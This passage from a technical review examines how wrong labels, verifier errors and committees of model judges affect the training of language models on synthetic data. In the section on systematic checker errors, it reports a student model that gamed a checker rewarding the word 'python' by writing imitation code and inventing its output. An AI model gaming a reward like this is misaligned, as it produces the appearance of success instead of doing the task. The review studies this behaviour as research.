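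Wrong labels did more damage when the model had several attempts. With one attempt, the model trained on wrong labels still beat the untrained model, but with more attempts it scored up to 6.1 points lower. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model earns easy rewards for mistakes it already tends to make and so explores less. Its average reward was 149 per cent higher on wrong labels than on clean ones.

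"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results. Shao and colleagues found a gap of 5.0 points on MATH-500 between training on wrong and correct labels, and removing the correct labels hidden among the wrong ones widened it to 9.0. Those hidden labels therefore explain some of the surprising gain from wrong labels, but most of it remains, and Zhu and Kang's format-reward comparison suggests that much of the rest has little to do with the labels' content. A developer might also reasonably accept a loss of 1.5 points at 10 per cent noise if the alternative were expensive expert review.

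Labels unrelated to the problem did much more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. A label that the student never gives as an answer produces no update, so the harm may come from accidental matches. If one of 16 attempts happens to match, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9, so training strongly favours an attempt that was probably bad.

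### Human errors in BIRD

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made, using BIRD, a dataset for text-to-SQL (turning a question in ordinary language into a database query). Earlier audits had found errors in more than half of its annotations. Questions are often ambiguous, and a query that looks right can fail on the contents of the database.

The researchers reviewed 600 training items. One researcher proposed corrections, another checked each one, and a third helped settle disagreements. They corrected 372 items, or 62 per cent. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions, and tested them on a separate set of BIRD questions that others had already corrected.

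Training on the original items gave 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower accuracy. This is perhaps the most useful evidence for developers, because the errors are natural, the two training sets contain the same number of items, and the result doesn't depend on Qwen2.5-Math. It also shows how much careful human correction can help, although the model saw each of the 600 items ten times, which may have made the errors more harmful.

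### False acceptances and false rejections

A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of verifier error at once, so studies of wrong labels can't tell which does the harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, varied the two separately. Their theory depends on one number:

J = 1 − false-rejection rate − false-acceptance rate

J is the chance that a correct attempt earns a reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. If J is positive, training makes correct attempts more common. If J is zero, the student drifts, and if J is negative, the student gets worse. The model judge from MATH-500 has a J of 1 − 0.162 − 0.336 ≈ 0.50, so in theory its errors slow learning without changing the end result.

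Experiments on Python programming confirmed the change of direction at J = 0. But verifiers with the same J weren't equally good. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, at a J of 0.3 the student scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier. Noise that in theory only slows learning can still lower the final score when the training budget is fixed.

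The formula also helps explain why some wrong labels do more harm than others. If the coat problem's stored answer is $80 and every wrong attempt gives $80, every reward is reversed and J for this problem is −1. If the stored answer were $12 and the student never gave it, J would be 0 and the problem would only waste compute. A dataset can have a positive average J and still teach the wrong thing on particular problems. This is probably why studies that flip rewards at random find more tolerance of wrong rewards than Zhu and Kang did. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with 30 per cent reversed.

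Real verifiers make systematic errors, which a student model can learn to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers and trained two models with it.

| Error added to the checker | Effect on the student |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning while the student abandons the format |
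| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Learning stalls once almost every attempt earns a reward |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Learning stalls |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 64.3 per cent when the student was rewarded for writing "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent when it was rewarded for writing "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with the perfect checker. "Certainly" was harmless in itself, and the student put it in front of mostly correct reasoning. To earn the "python" reward, the student began writing imitation code and inventing its output. Shao and colleagues had rewarded the same word in Qwen2.5-Math and improved its mathematics, because that model was already good at reasoning in code.

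The collapse happened even though few attempts triggered the error at the start, so a low error rate before training does not show that a verifier is safe for RLVR. False rejections were less dangerous in these tests because the student could learn to avoid them.

Labels that change during training add another risk. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the student's most common answer as the label. Performance improved and then fell sharply, as wrong labels reinforced the mistakes that had produced them. Ignoring the wrong labels kept training stable. Shao and colleagues set their majority labels before training, which may be one reason they saw no such collapse.

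### Why SOAR's wrong answers could still help

SOAR's problems helped its student although only about a third of them had fully correct solutions. This doesn't contradict Zhu and Kang, who found that their student did worse with wrong labels than with correct ones. SOAR compared training with the new problems to training without them. The same dataset could therefore help a student, but help it less than a version with correct answers would.

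The studies also differ in other ways that could matter.

One difference is the stage of training. SOAR's student had never solved the real training problems in 128 attempts, so it rarely had anything to learn from. Easier problems could still teach it a useful method, even with unreliable answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already learn from problems with correct answers, so wrong answers could do it more harm.

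SOAR's collections were also tiny, with at most 256 problems, while Zhu and Kang used 12,769. A small set can have a large effect. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points by training it on eight correctly labelled problems. The same training raised the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model SOAR used, by 10.8 points. A student may therefore need only a few good problems among the bad ones, but small size alone doesn't make wrong labels safe. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's maths results got worse once half or more of the labels were wrong, while its training reward hardly changed, which suggests it was memorising the wrong labels.

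SOAR had two safeguards, both based on real problems with known answers. The teacher's reward depended on these problems, so synthetic sets that did too much harm scored badly, and the final students trained on them alongside the synthetic problems. Zhu and Kang's fully mislabelled set had neither safeguard.

The kind of error may matter most. A wrong label does little damage if the student rarely gives that answer, because the verifier still rejects the student's other mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with majority-vote labels in which only 37 per cent of the labels were correct at the start, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Zhu and Kang's labels were answers that the model tended to give, which is close to the worst case. For SOAR, it would be more informative to know how often the student reproduced its teacher's mistakes than to know the share of wrong solutions.

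The kind of error has the most direct support of these explanations, because Egashira and colleagues varied it while keeping the task and models the same. Rahman and colleagues varied the number of problems and the share of wrong labels, but in separate experiments. SOAR's real problems and its student's early stage may plausibly have mattered too, but that is a guess. Removing the real problems from the final training would show how much they protected the student.

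## What jobs do committees of models do?

A teacher can make the same mistake every time it answers a question, so asking it again may not help. Asking other models might, and this is the basic case for a committee. Developers use committees for four jobs, each of which guards against a different error:

| Job | Usual rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Several teachers write problems or solutions | Pool the results, or keep the best one | One model's repetition and narrow range |
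| Several solvers answer the same problem | Store the most common answer | A mistake that one model makes habitually |
| Several judges assess an item | Majority, unanimity or a weighted vote, sometimes after a debate | One judge's biases and random errors |
| Disagreement between models marks an item | Look for items on which the models split | Training sets full of problems that are too easy or broken |

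For the coat problem, a developer could ask five different models instead of sampling one model sixteen times. If three answer $75 and two answer $80, the pipeline stores $75. Models that solve the problem themselves don't see a proposed answer, so they can't accept one because it looks plausible, as a judge might.

### How the voting rule changes the errors

The model judge from the MATH-500 comparison accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones. Suppose a developer had three judges with these error rates, and their mistakes were unrelated. All three would then accept the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.336³, or 3.8 per cent. Similar calculations give the other figures:

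| Rule | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| Any one of three accepts | 70.7 | 0.4 |
| At least two of three accept | 26.3 | 7.0 |
| All three accept | 3.8 | 41.2 |

A majority vote reduces both false acceptances and false rejections. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false acceptances but rejects two-fifths of the good items. Real committees gain less because their members make some of the same mistakes.

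A weighted vote gives better judges more influence. For yes-or-no verdicts with unrelated errors, the best weight for a judge that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge with 90 per cent accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 70 per cent gets 0.85, so one 90 per cent judge outvotes two 70 per cent judges. The developer needs some items with known answers to estimate these accuracies.

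Developers use both unanimity and majority voting. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, generated pairs of sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They discarded every pair whose label the student predicted, then kept a remaining pair only if all three judges agreed with its label. A strict rule makes sense here because the first step tends to raise the share of mislabelled pairs, since a student that is right will disagree with a wrong label. *SynthAVE* (2026) used majority voting, which is more lenient, to check labels for products in online shops. Its 21 judges combined seven model families with three prompts each. The majority agreed with 88.9 per cent of the labels, which the pipeline accepted without human review.

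The choice of members also matters. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested unanimous committees of one to six models on database queries, and some committees did much better than others of the same size. The weakest model, judging alone, did no better than guessing on queries from almost every source, yet under a unanimity rule such a model can block a query that every other member accepts.

### Several teachers

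In *R1-SyntheticVL*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4) to write problems with pictures. Each model identifies what an example problem tests, then varies the problem, for example by changing the numbers, swapping what is given with what is asked, or applying the same reasoning to a new scene. An image generator draws the picture. A 7B student scored 70.8 per cent on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, when trained on problems made directly with the image generator, and 73.0 per cent when trained on problems from the four-model procedure. The procedure also added the analysis and the rewriting strategies, so the number of models may not explain the gain.

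A second model is useful only if it is good at the job it is given. In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) varied the models in a fixed procedure, in which one model answered a prompt, a reviewer suggested improvements and the first model revised its answer. GPT-4o then compared the result with an unaided answer from Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts. Llama's revised answers won 71.8 per cent of the time with Gemma-2-9B as the reviewer, and 65.8 per cent when Llama reviewed itself. Llama's reviews made Gemma's answers worse, lowering their win rate from 66.6 per cent without review to 61.8 per cent.

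### APIGen-MT: review, revision and conversation

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, use a committee to improve items as well as reject them. Their pipeline creates training conversations for customer-service agents, which are models that talk to customers and call functions to look up or change records. It uses the simulated shop and airline databases of τ-bench, a benchmark for such agents. One early mistake can ruin a long conversation, so the pipeline settles the task before it generates any dialogue:

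1. A model receives a selection of functions, company rules, customer data and a persona. It writes a blueprint, which consists of the customer's request, the function calls that fulfil it and the information the customer should receive.
2. A program runs the calls and records how the database changes. Further tests check that the calls obey the company's rules.
3. A committee of models compares the request with the recorded changes. Each member gives a score of 0 or 1 for correctness, completeness, whether the customer gets the requested information, and creativity. The majority decides each score, and the blueprint passes if its average is high enough.
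4. If the blueprint fails at either stage, a model condenses the objections into advice, and the first model tries again. It gets up to three rounds of feedback for shop tasks and five for airline tasks.
5. One model plays the customer and reveals the details gradually, while GPT-4o plays the agent. The pipeline tries each task up to three times and keeps a conversation only if the final database and the agent's answers match the blueprint.

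Suppose a customer asks to return a lamp, but the blueprint's function calls return a lamp and a chair. The calls run correctly and may break no rule, so they can pass step 2. The committee's job is to flag the chair, which the customer never mentioned. If the committee misses it, step 5 will probably catch the mistake, because an agent that follows the request will return only the lamp, and the final database won't match the one the blueprint's calls produce.

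The pipeline also builds longer tasks by joining blueprints that have already passed. It checks the company's rules again, since two valid tasks can conflict (one might return an order that the other cancels), and sends the combined request back to the committee.

With feedback, 70 per cent of blueprints eventually passed, compared with 28 per cent without it. The conversation stage succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Prabhakar and colleagues credit the committee and the revisions together for the higher pass rate, but their comparison tests only the feedback. A committee that voted without giving reasons could only lower the pass rate. The same two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, wrote, reviewed and acted out the tasks, so some judges probably assessed their own model's work.

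Prabhakar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the resulting conversations, together with other function-calling data. The success rate on τ-bench rose from 38.2 to 56.2 per cent for a 70B model and from 24.7 to 54.6 per cent for a 32B model. GPT-4o, which had played the agent in the training conversations, scored 52.9 per cent. Both students could outperform it because they trained only on its successes. They had also trained with τ-bench's own functions and rules, which other models had not. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a separate function-calling benchmark, the 70B model scored 75.1 per cent and GPT-4o at most 47.6. No student was trained on data made without the committee, so it is unknown how much the committee contributed to these gains.

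### TheoremForge: does the formal statement mean the same thing?

Running a program can't settle every question about meaning. *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026) translates mathematical problems into Lean and then tries to prove them. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid for the translated statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. In one faulty translation, the formula contained k − 2c + 1, which should be negative for some values of k and c. The translation treated both as natural numbers, for which Lean turns any negative difference into zero. The statement still compiled, even though this changed its meaning.

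Tao and Xu had models vote on whether each proved statement matched its original, drawing on a pool of seven: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen-Max and two versions of DeepSeek V3.2. The model that had driven the translation could not vote, which usually left six judges. A statement needed at least half the votes to pass, so a 3–3 tie was enough. The table shows the results for 2,000 problems. The baseline used two specialist models, one for translating and one for proving, without the rest of the workflow.

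| Requirement | TheoremForge (% of problems) | Baseline (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof, no vote | 14.45 | 12.55 |
| Valid proof and at least one vote | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Valid proof and a majority | 12.6 | 8.6 |
| Valid proof and every vote | 6.2 | 4.2 |

For TheoremForge, a majority of the judges accepted 87 per cent of the proved statements, but all of them accepted only 43 per cent. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority would therefore roughly halve the dataset. The votes alone can't show whether the disputed statements were faulty. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other judges on only 54 to 72 per cent of statements, while most other pairs agreed on more than 75 per cent. Tao and Xu conclude that a majority vote usefully limits the influence of one unusual judge, but GPT-5.2 might have detected errors that the others missed.

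The exclusion rule has two weaknesses. First, it set a lower threshold for TheoremForge, whose statements needed three votes from six judges, while the baseline's needed four from seven. This can't explain all of TheoremForge's advantage, because it also did better when one vote was enough, a rule under which the extra judge helps the baseline. Second, the rule bars a model from judging its own output but doesn't bar models that closely resemble it. In the large run, Gemini 3 Pro could vote on translations produced by Gemini 3 Flash, although the two models agreed on 90 per cent of statements.

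The committee measured the quality of the finished proofs but did not filter the training data. During translation, a single model checked the meaning of each statement. If it found a fault and rewrote the statement, the new version passed as soon as it compiled. Another 1,338 translations came from problems that the pipeline failed to prove, so the committee never voted on them. Each proof that passed the majority vote cost $0.48 at API prices, excluding the specialist models, which ran on a local server. Tao and Xu have not yet measured how much the data improves a student model.

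### Looking for problems that split the models

The four teachers in *R1-SyntheticVL* also act as judges. Each one tries to solve every new problem, and the pipeline counts how many of their answers match the stored answer:

- If none match, the pipeline discards the problem as probably faulty.
- If one, two or three match, it keeps the problem. It also analyses why the judges disagreed and adds the findings to the teachers' instructions, so that they write more problems of this kind.
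- If all four match, it keeps the problem but doesn't use it to guide later ones.

Discarding every problem that no judge solves removes valid hard problems along with faulty ones, and those hard problems may be the ones a strong student model most needs. If each of four judges has a 20 per cent chance of solving a valid problem, and their failures are independent, all four will fail 0.8⁴ = 41 per cent of the time. If each has a 10 per cent chance, all four will fail 66 per cent of the time.

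The rule can also let wrong answers through. Suppose one of the models writes the coat problem with a stored answer of $80 and makes the same mistake when it acts as a judge. The other three answer $75. One answer matches, so the pipeline keeps the wrong answer and treats the problem as a valuable hard case. TheoremForge's ban on models judging their own work would prevent this.

Adding the judges raised the student's MathVista score from 73.0 to 74.6 per cent, and using their disagreements to guide the teachers raised it to 75.6. A single judge might have provided much of the first gain by removing unsolvable problems, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try one.

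Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, measure disagreement by the quality of the answers instead of counting correct ones. They start from 100,000 instructions, each with answers from 19 models and scores from reward models, which are models trained to rate answers. Each instruction gets three measures:

- Difficulty is the average score with its sign reversed.
- Separability is the variance of the scores.
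- Stability is how closely the ranking by score follows the ranking by size within each model family.

Suppose four models score 9, 8, 3 and 2 on one instruction, and 6, 6, 5 and 5 on another. Both instructions average 5.5, so they are equally difficult, but their variances are 9.25 and 0.25. The first is much more informative about what separates good models from bad ones. The method puts the three measures on a common scale, adds them with weights of 1, 1 and 2, and picks about 1,000 instructions spread over ten clusters of similar topics. The student then trains on the best-scoring answer to each instruction.

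This work includes one of the few tests of a committee against a single model. Li, Yang and colleagues selected data with each measure separately, using either all 19 models or only one large model, and trained four small students on the results. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers, the committee's data did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and its average lead across all 24 was 3.7 points. But the committee also supplied the answers that the students imitated, and the best of 19 answers is usually better than one model's only answer, so the gain may owe as much to better answers as to better selection. The method also takes a lot of computation unless the answers already exist, since choosing 1,000 instructions required 1.9 million answers.

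### One judge, a jury or a debate

Some training methods use preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Arif and colleagues compared three ways for models to pick the better one. They tested six models as single judges, then every possible jury of two to six of them. In the debates, three participants with the roles of psychologist, critic and member of the public discussed the scores before voting. The researchers measured agreement with human choices by Cohen's kappa:

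κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge agrees with people 75 per cent of the time and chance alone would give 50 per cent, κ is 0.5. The table shows the best result of each type on three datasets.

| Dataset | GPT-4o alone | Best single judge | Best jury | Best debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairEval | 0.327 | 0.389 | 0.428 | 0.404 |
| PandaLM | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.673 | 0.654 |
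| MT-Bench | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.429 | 0.402 |

Juries came first on two datasets, and debate never beat the best jury. But there were 57 possible juries and only six single judges, so the best jury had more chances to score well by luck. Its largest lead was on FairEval, which has only 80 items, and the jury that won there scored only 0.604 on PandaLM.

Arif and colleagues chose GPT-4o alone as the judge for their own dataset. They considered it more consistent and cheaper to run, and it could not favour its own answers because Llama and Gemma had written them all. The consistency argument is weak, since a jury of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-2-27B averaged 0.490 over the three datasets, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.475. Cost is a better reason, because the jury needs three verdicts where GPT-4o needs one. All these models date from 2024, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

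Debate can also show a teacher what to fix. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generates examples for training small models to detect when a chatbot breaks a company's rules. An "advocate" model defends each example's label and never changes its position, while the judges can change theirs after each round. The example passes if all the judges accept the label in the same round. Otherwise, the generator revises it using their objections, and drops it after too many failures. A version of GPT-4.1-nano trained on this data scored 96 per cent on a human-curated test of one rule, up from 52 per cent before training. Mazza and Levi report that the debate was critical to the quality of the data. However, the debate favours acceptance, because the advocate argues only for the label and the judges get several chances to agree.

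In one of their examples, the rule concerned customers who send the same message three times. The customer asked in turn whether adding bets to a combined bet would raise the payout, whether adding them would lower it, and whether removing bets would lower it. The messages were labeled as different questions. Only one of the two judges agreed with that label in the first round, and by the second round both judges had switched positions. The generator resolved the disagreement by replacing one of the questions with one about cashing out early, which made the label easier to accept but the example less useful for teaching where the rule's limits lie.

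## How many independent opinions does a committee give?

The voting calculations for three judges assumed that their mistakes were unrelated. But language models learn from much of the same text, and sometimes from each other's output, so their mistakes are usually related. A committee of nine models can therefore provide much less information than nine independent opinions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

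The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet made the classic argument for committees in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, p is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero instead.

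With a p of 0.7, a majority of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time, a majority of nine 90.1 per cent and a majority of twenty-five 98.3 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give an upper limit on the chance that the majority of n members is wrong:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

For 101 members with a p of 0.7, the limit is about 0.03 per cent.

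Judges' errors are independent if knowing that one judge got an item wrong doesn't help you predict whether another did. They aren't independent when some items are harder than others, or when a problem has a tempting wrong answer. In the extreme case, if nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes, the committee is also right 70 per cent of the time.

Repeated samples from a single model are independent on any one problem, but the chance of a correct answer varies from problem to problem. As samples are added, the vote becomes nearly certain to settle on the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 open-weight models and up to 30 samples per problem. On GSM8K, the share of problems with at least one correct sample rose from 34.3 to 54.4 per cent, but voting captured almost none of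 this increase. Most of the models had to answer before giving any reasoning, which is probably why voting helped much less than it did in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Counting effective votes

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 30 per cent of items, they will both be wrong on 9 per cent of all items when φ is 0, and on about 17 per cent when φ is 0.391.

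To see what this does to a committee, consider how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give its variance for k judges with error rate ε and average correlation φ:

variance = (ε(1 − ε) / k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For independent judges, the last factor is 1 and the variance is ε(1 − ε)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges that would have the same variance as the real committee:

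n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. For nine judges with a φ of 0.391, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18 votes. Adding judges soon stops helping, because n_eff can never exceed 1/φ:

| Judges | Effective votes, φ = 0.391 | Effective votes, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
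| 100 | 2.52 | 4.81 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

The effective number of votes doesn't measure how good the votes are. Two independent votes from excellent judges can be worth more than five from poor ones.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the better of two hypotheses. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. A further test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, in which the judge picks the better of two answers.

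To predict how well independent judges would do, Kohli first measured how often each judge made each kind of mistake, separately for items of low, medium and high difficulty. Kohli then simulated votes using those error rates, with no other connection between the judges. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges | Effective votes |
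|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

The committee was never clearly better than its best member, and on three datasets it was clearly worse. But Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best member, which varied by dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI but scored only 68.3 per cent on MNLI, 3.7 points below the committee. A vote still gives developers who don't know which model is best for a task some protection against picking a weak one. On MNLI, the committee beat its average member by about 4.5 points.

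Unanimity was useful evidence that a label was correct, but far from proof. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was correct for 90.9 per cent of them. Accuracy on the remaining items was 63.1 per cent. Kohli calculated that independent judges would be wrong on only about 0.02 per cent of unanimous items, compared with the 9.1 per cent observed.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers raised the MNLI score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, lowered it to 70.7. Across all four datasets, neither method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the committee's actual score and the score predicted for independent judges. A method that also accounted for correlations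 between judges closed 20.6 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, reducing the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

These results have limits. Kohli counts the label most people chose as correct, and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. If the judges share a reasonable interpretation that most people rejected, the method counts it as a shared error. This can't explain most of the result, because the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. All the tasks offer only two or three answers, so judges that are wrong about the same item often have to give the same wrong answer. The committee also included older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models' errors might be more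 or less correlated.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

Newer models may well be more alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from more than 350 models and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. On a set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On a second set, answered by 349 models and made up mostly of ten-option questions, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

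Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own were wrong. In a data pipeline, a judge weaker than the teacher could therefore reject some of the teacher's best answers.

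*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them much newer than Kohli's, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so voting often failed to select a correct answer that was available. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

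This was a hard test for voting because the weakest models scored below 60 per cent and their votes counted as much as those of the strongest. The vote still beat the average model by almost 10 points, and only four of the fifteen models outscored the vote. A committee of those four might also have done better, but Manrique and colleagues didn't report results for one.

Laddha and colleagues also found no improvement when all the members were good. They gave 16 small models, with up to 14B parameters, a question, a reference solution and a student's answer, and asked whether the student was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time. They then tested all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61 per cent and the worst 88.82. The best jury's lead over Phi-4 was too small to distinguish from chance, even with almost 65,000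 verdicts.

Choosing models from different developers makes their opinions only slightly more independent. In Kohli's committee, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the committee's accuracy by 1.3 points.

### What shared mistakes do to a filter

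Suppose a teacher writes 10,000 items, and 3,000 of them are bad. Each of three judges accepts 20 per cent of bad items and 90 per cent of good ones, and the pipeline keeps an item only if all three accept it.

If the judges' errors are independent, a bad item passes all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and a good one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. The pipeline then keeps 24 bad items and 5,103 good ones. If the judges always give the same verdict, the second and third add nothing, and the pipeline keeps 600 bad items and 6,300 good ones.

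For a case in between, suppose the judges act as a single judge on 39.1 per cent of items and give independent verdicts on the rest. This assumption is crude, but it makes the correlation between any two judges 0.391, the same as in Kohli's committee.

| Judges' errors | Bad items kept | Good items kept | Total kept | Share of kept items that are bad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 5,103 | 5,127 | 0.5 |
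| Partly shared | 249 | 5,571 | 5,820 | 4.3 |
| Identical | 600 | 6,300 | 6,900 | 8.7 |

When the judges share some of their errors, about ten times as many bad items pass as when their errors are independent. The committee still halves the share of bad data compared with one judge, but it costs three times as much and keeps 729 fewer good items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for two judges that accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

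chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20 per cent of false claims and φ is 0.391, both will accept 10.3 per cent of false claims. Cutting φ to 0.2, roughly half, lowers this to 7.2 per cent. Halving each judge's rate of accepting false claims while leaving φ at 0.391 lowers it further, to 4.5 per cent.

Experiments with 15 open-weight models fit this pattern. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but this rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

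Shared mistakes are hard to detect without correct answers, since agreement looks the same whether the models are both right or both wrong. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that uses pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses pairs where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Across three datasets, the typical share of jointly accepted claims that were false ranged from 8 to 37 per cent, based on the models' ordinary verdicts adjusted for a tendency to say yes. The test could confirm a share of only 2 to 11 per cent.

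### What debate does to independence

In a debate, judges read each other's arguments before their final vote, so their final opinions aren't independent even if their initial ones were. Debate is worthwhile only if the arguments correct more mistakes than they spread.

Laddha and colleagues tested debates in which three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. Debate lowered accuracy in every setup. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, each with a different level of randomness, scored 87.04 per cent together, against 87.81 for one copy reasoning alone. Three copies of Phi-4-mini lost 0.69 points. The best debate between different models scored 84.52 per cent, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

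Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge that is confident but wrong can persuade one that was right, and that a simple "correct" or "incorrect" gives the judges little to discuss. Their results cover small models, one debate procedure and yes-or-no verdicts, so debate may work better when judges have to explain what is wrong with an item. The debates in *BARRED*, for example, gave the generator objections it could use in revisions.

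When debate does help, it may be because the models get extra time to think. Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model revise their answers after seeing those of their teammates. With five copies, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1 per cent to 61.9 per cent after two rounds of revision. The number of teammates made almost no difference, with a gain of 26.5 points for one teammate and 26.6 for 29. The models had first answered without reasoning, and revision gave them a chance to work the problem out. A single copy with five times as many tokens gained 12.4 points without any discussion.

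### Agreement on a number

Kohli's judges chose between two or three labels, but a mathematics problem can have endless possible answers. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must agree, whereas two that both get a number wrong may give different numbers, and the disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the pipeline stores an answer whenever they agree. The table shows what share of the stored answers would be wrong. For questions with four and ten options, it uses Kim and colleagues' figures for how often two models agree when both are wrong, which are 60 and 42 per cent respectively.

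| Type of answer | Stored answers that are wrong, independent errors (%) | Stored answers that are wrong, φ = 0.391 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.9 | 12.7 |
| Four options | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Mostly ten options | 2.6 | 5.8 |

When judges' errors are correlated, fewer than half as many wrong answers pass an agreement check on a question with about ten options as on a yes-or-no question. For a problem with a numerical answer, it is therefore better to have the committee solve it than judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The effective number of votes doesn't measure this advantage, because it counts two judges as failing together whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ.

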